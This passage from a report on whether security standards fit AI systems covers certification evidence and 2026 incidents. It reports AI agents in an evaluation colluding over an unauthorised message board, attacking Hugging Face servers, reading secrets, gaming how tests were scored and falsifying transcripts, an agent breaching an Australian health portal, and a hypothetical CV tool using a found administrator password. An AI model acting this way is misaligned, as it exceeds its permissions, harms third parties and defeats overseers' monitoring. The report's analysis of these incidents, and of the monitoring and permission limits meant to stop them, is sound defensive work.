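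| EUCC certificate for a ranking that resists manipulation | Not while a layman can manipulate it in a day | Not applicable |
| AIC4 report | Yes, for a cloud service | An auditor examined how the vendor tests and protects the model |
| EU declaration of conformity | Yes, and the AI Act will require it | The vendor takes legal responsibility for its own assessment |

ISO/IEC 27001 is still worth asking for, because a vendor that can't control its passwords is unlikely to protect its training data, and the certificate is fairly easy to compare across vendors. ISO/IEC 42001 adds something if the scope includes the team that develops the model. An AIC4 report would be the most useful item on the list, provided the employer reads the auditor's findings.

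Vendors often also display the certificates of their cloud host or language model supplier, which cover only that company's work. For example, the host may run excellent data centres while the CV vendor gives its tool permission to delete every applicant's record.

The employer can ask for the rest in its contract. Beltrán Pardo and colleagues want ENISA to write standard clauses that make AI vendors prove they meet a security baseline and keep monitoring their systems. Until those clauses exist, the employer could write its own, requiring the vendor to provide the results and conditions of a test with hostile CVs and to run a new test whenever it changes the language model.

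## Do security standards prevent breaches?

Organisations with a basic security certificate make far fewer insurance claims for cyberattacks than organisations without one, but the published figures don't show how much of the difference is due to the certificate. Standards written for AI, such as ETSI's from 2025, are too new to have a comparable record. Three incidents from 2026 give some idea of what the AI standards might have prevented.

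### Cyber Essentials

The UK government launched the Cyber Essentials scheme in 2014 to protect organisations against common attacks from the internet. It covers firewalls, secure settings, user access, malicious software and security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and submits the result for review. For Cyber Essentials Plus, assessors also test the organisation's systems.

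DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) surveyed 606 organisations that had held the certificate and 516 that never had. Of the first group, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. This is weak evidence that the controls work, because organisations without the certificate were similarly confident about their own security. The evaluation didn't try to count successful attacks, because an organisation may rarely experience one and victims may not report them.

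Insurance claims are a better measure. In 2022 data, organisations with the Cyber Essentials certificate made 80% fewer claims than those with the same insurance policy but no certificate. The cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, put the figure at 92% in her 2024 speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* and said the government could now "prove" that the scheme improves security.

Neither figure proves that security standards prevent breaches, because careful organisations are more likely to get certified. Suppose that 1% of careful organisations and 6% of careless ones make a claim each year, with or without a certificate. If all certified organisations are careful and 80% of the others are careless, the claim rates would be 1% and 5%, so certified organisations would make 80% fewer claims even though the certificate had no effect.

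The survey offers some support for this explanation, since certified organisations thought they would very probably have adopted the controls anyway. But 35% said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it. Those organisations weren't necessarily more careful than others, though government suppliers may differ in other ways. Comparing the same organisations before and after certification would give better evidence. The consultants considered this but chose a faster design.

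DSIT also cites direct evidence about the controls. In a 2015 study by Such and colleagues, the controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet, and none were mitigated without them. The certificate therefore probably accounts for at least part of the gap in claims, wherever it leads organisations to adopt controls they would otherwise have lacked. The CV vendor would benefit from the same controls, but none of them would stop an instruction hidden in a CV.

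### ISO/IEC 27001

Evidence on ISO/IEC 27001 is less direct. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examined 111 certification announcements and found that the companies' share prices rose more than expected. Investors may have expected fewer breaches, but they may also have expected certification to attract new customers.

DSIT's survey included 53 organisations with ISO/IEC 27001 certification but not Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, so the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. But the result is plausible, because companies choose their own controls under ISO/IEC 27001.

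### Three incidents from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI for six days. The investigators used AI agents for much of the analysis, and these were often unreliable, so the counts are approximate.

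OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's own systems. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with its public models.

The Medicare breach happened a few weeks earlier, on 19 June Australian time. An internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but didn't email the agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency took another day and a half to notice the email.

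Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, said the data consisted of aggregated statistics and the system hadn't "in any way been compromised", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). His claim about the system is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's email, which said the model had read internal program files and created a test file on the server.

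In October, thieves took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. They used an engineer's compromised computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two other developers' systems, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). They moved 233 million units of one currency in four minutes. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the theft began, and Binance said that having to build new procedures for revoking permissions had slowed its response.

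### Would the standards have helped?

ETSI's standard contains at least one relevant provision for each incident, though none would clearly have prevented it:

| Incident | Most relevant ETSI provision | Why it might not have been enough |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Limit the system's permissions (required) | The agents used previously unknown flaws to get around the limits |
| Medicare portal | Analyse the logs (recommended) | It could have shortened the delay but not stopped the breach |
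| Binance | Limit the AI tool's permissions (required) | The thieves also had stolen credentials and might have found another route |

Limiting permissions might have helped most. The agents in OpenAI's test were supposed to be isolated, but they shared a software installation service that could reach the internet. A strict reviewer might have asked why they needed to share it. The published account of the Binance incident doesn't explain why an AI tool used from one engineer's computer could help someone take over two others.

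Better log analysis alone would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed the message board in late May, and a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff on call let the evaluation continue. Under a stricter rule introduced since then, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

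ETSI's standard would also have done little for Services Australia, which was neither OpenAI's customer nor a user of its agent, because the standard recommends but does not require support for outsiders after an incident.

Ordinary security weaknesses contributed to all three incidents. The Medicare portal had a flaw that anyone could exploit without a password, and a fake job interview helped the thieves get into Binance. This supports ENISA's view that general security standards still matter for AI. However, incidents show only which defences failed, not how many other attacks those defences prevented.

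### Is an AI system's own misconduct a security matter?

The Binance theft is clearly a cybersecurity incident, but the two OpenAI cases are harder to classify. Article 15 of the AI Act requires a system to resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter its behaviour, and CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, prEN 18282, is organised around the attacks the article lists. As far as anyone has reported, no outsider altered OpenAI's agents. Article 15 wouldn't have applied to these tests anyway, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale.

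The same problem could arise in a product that the Act does cover. Suppose the CV tool can't open an attachment, finds an administrator's password in the applicant database and uses it to fetch the file from another system. No applicant told it to do this. The vendor could argue that the tool hadn't been attacked, so its cybersecurity hadn't failed. An authority might reply that Article 15 also covers "model flaws", a term the Act doesn't define.

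One view is that such conduct belongs under safety rules, because it results from how developers train and test their models. OpenAI blames the Hugging Face incident partly on misalignment, meaning the models acted against the goals of their assigned tasks. Its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating. The test also included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

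OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible. An assessor who specialises in breaking into products may not be the best person to judge whether this training has worked. The AI Act has separate requirements on robustness and human oversight, which apply even when there is no attacker.

The victim of a break-in has to respond before it knows the cause. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's apology to Australia, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), calls for ways to disclose and respond to such behaviour "whether malicious or unintentional".

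Misconduct and manipulation can also be hard to tell apart. During the attack, one agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and paused, then continued after another agent told it to go ahead. If a criminal had posted that message, security specialists would have called it prompt injection. It is unclear whether another agent from the same company counts as an unauthorised third party.

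Many protections, such as limits on database permissions, work in either case. Australia's cyber agency, ASD (2026), advises organisations to monitor and log what their agents do, watch for unauthorised behaviour and have a way to stop the agents.

OpenAI's tests suggest that such measures can make a large difference. OpenAI had not applied all the safeguards from its public products to the internal evaluations. In a later test, adding the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That result may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the system during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for.

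Monitoring also depends on records that the agent can't change. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although only on a small scale.

Safety rules could reasonably address the causes of misconduct, while security standards limit what a system can reach and help people stop it. ETSI's requirement to limit permissions already fits this division because it applies whether or not there is an attacker. If a standard covered only attacks by outsiders, a vendor could test the CV tool against hostile applicants without checking what the tool does when it gets stuck.

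### Paperwork, speed and cost

A company that installs security updates is better protected, even if it does so only to win a contract. Critics often argue that companies treat standards as paperwork, and this is true of the organisations that sought Cyber Essentials mainly to win contracts and of ISO/IEC 27001 holders that lack basic controls. However, in DSIT's survey, 76% of Cyber Essentials users reported taking preventive steps beyond the required controls.

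Cyber Essentials Plus, which adds outside testing, is a stronger check. About a third of the organisations certified in the year to February 2024 had also earned it. However, the 80% figure for insurance claims doesn't separate the two levels, so we can't tell from it how much protection the tests add.

Another objection is that standards change too slowly to keep up with the faster attacks that ENISA has warned about. Standards bodies could revise their documents more often, and Cyber Essentials already reviews its controls every 12 months. Some measures, such as limits on permissions, also stay useful as attacks change.

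This reply is weaker for measures that depend on people reacting in time. OpenAI's 30-minute limit would have been too slow to stop the first transfers at Binance, which took four minutes. OpenAI hopes eventually to shut down its systems automatically in severe cases, but a false alarm can then interrupt legitimate work.

Cost is a particular concern for small firms. Only 0.2% of UK businesses with fewer than ten staff had Cyber Essentials certification, compared with 31% of those with at least 250. Users mostly found the scheme affordable, but this is weak evidence about firms that never joined. Low uptake may also reflect a lack of concern, since organisations that had never held the certificate rated their worry about an attack at 3.7 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for users.

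Certification can also save money. In DSIT's survey, 76% of users said it reduced the security checks that customers demanded of them. These savings are a stronger argument for inexpensive measures, such as updates and access controls, than for AI-specific tests, such as retraining 40 copies of the CV tool to see whether the vendor would detect poisoned feedback.

It is also hard to judge a voluntary scheme by national figures when few organisations join it. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* noted that UK cyberattacks were at record highs ten years after Cyber Essentials launched. But fewer than 1% of the more than 5 million eligible organisations were certified, so even a very effective scheme would hardly have changed the national total.
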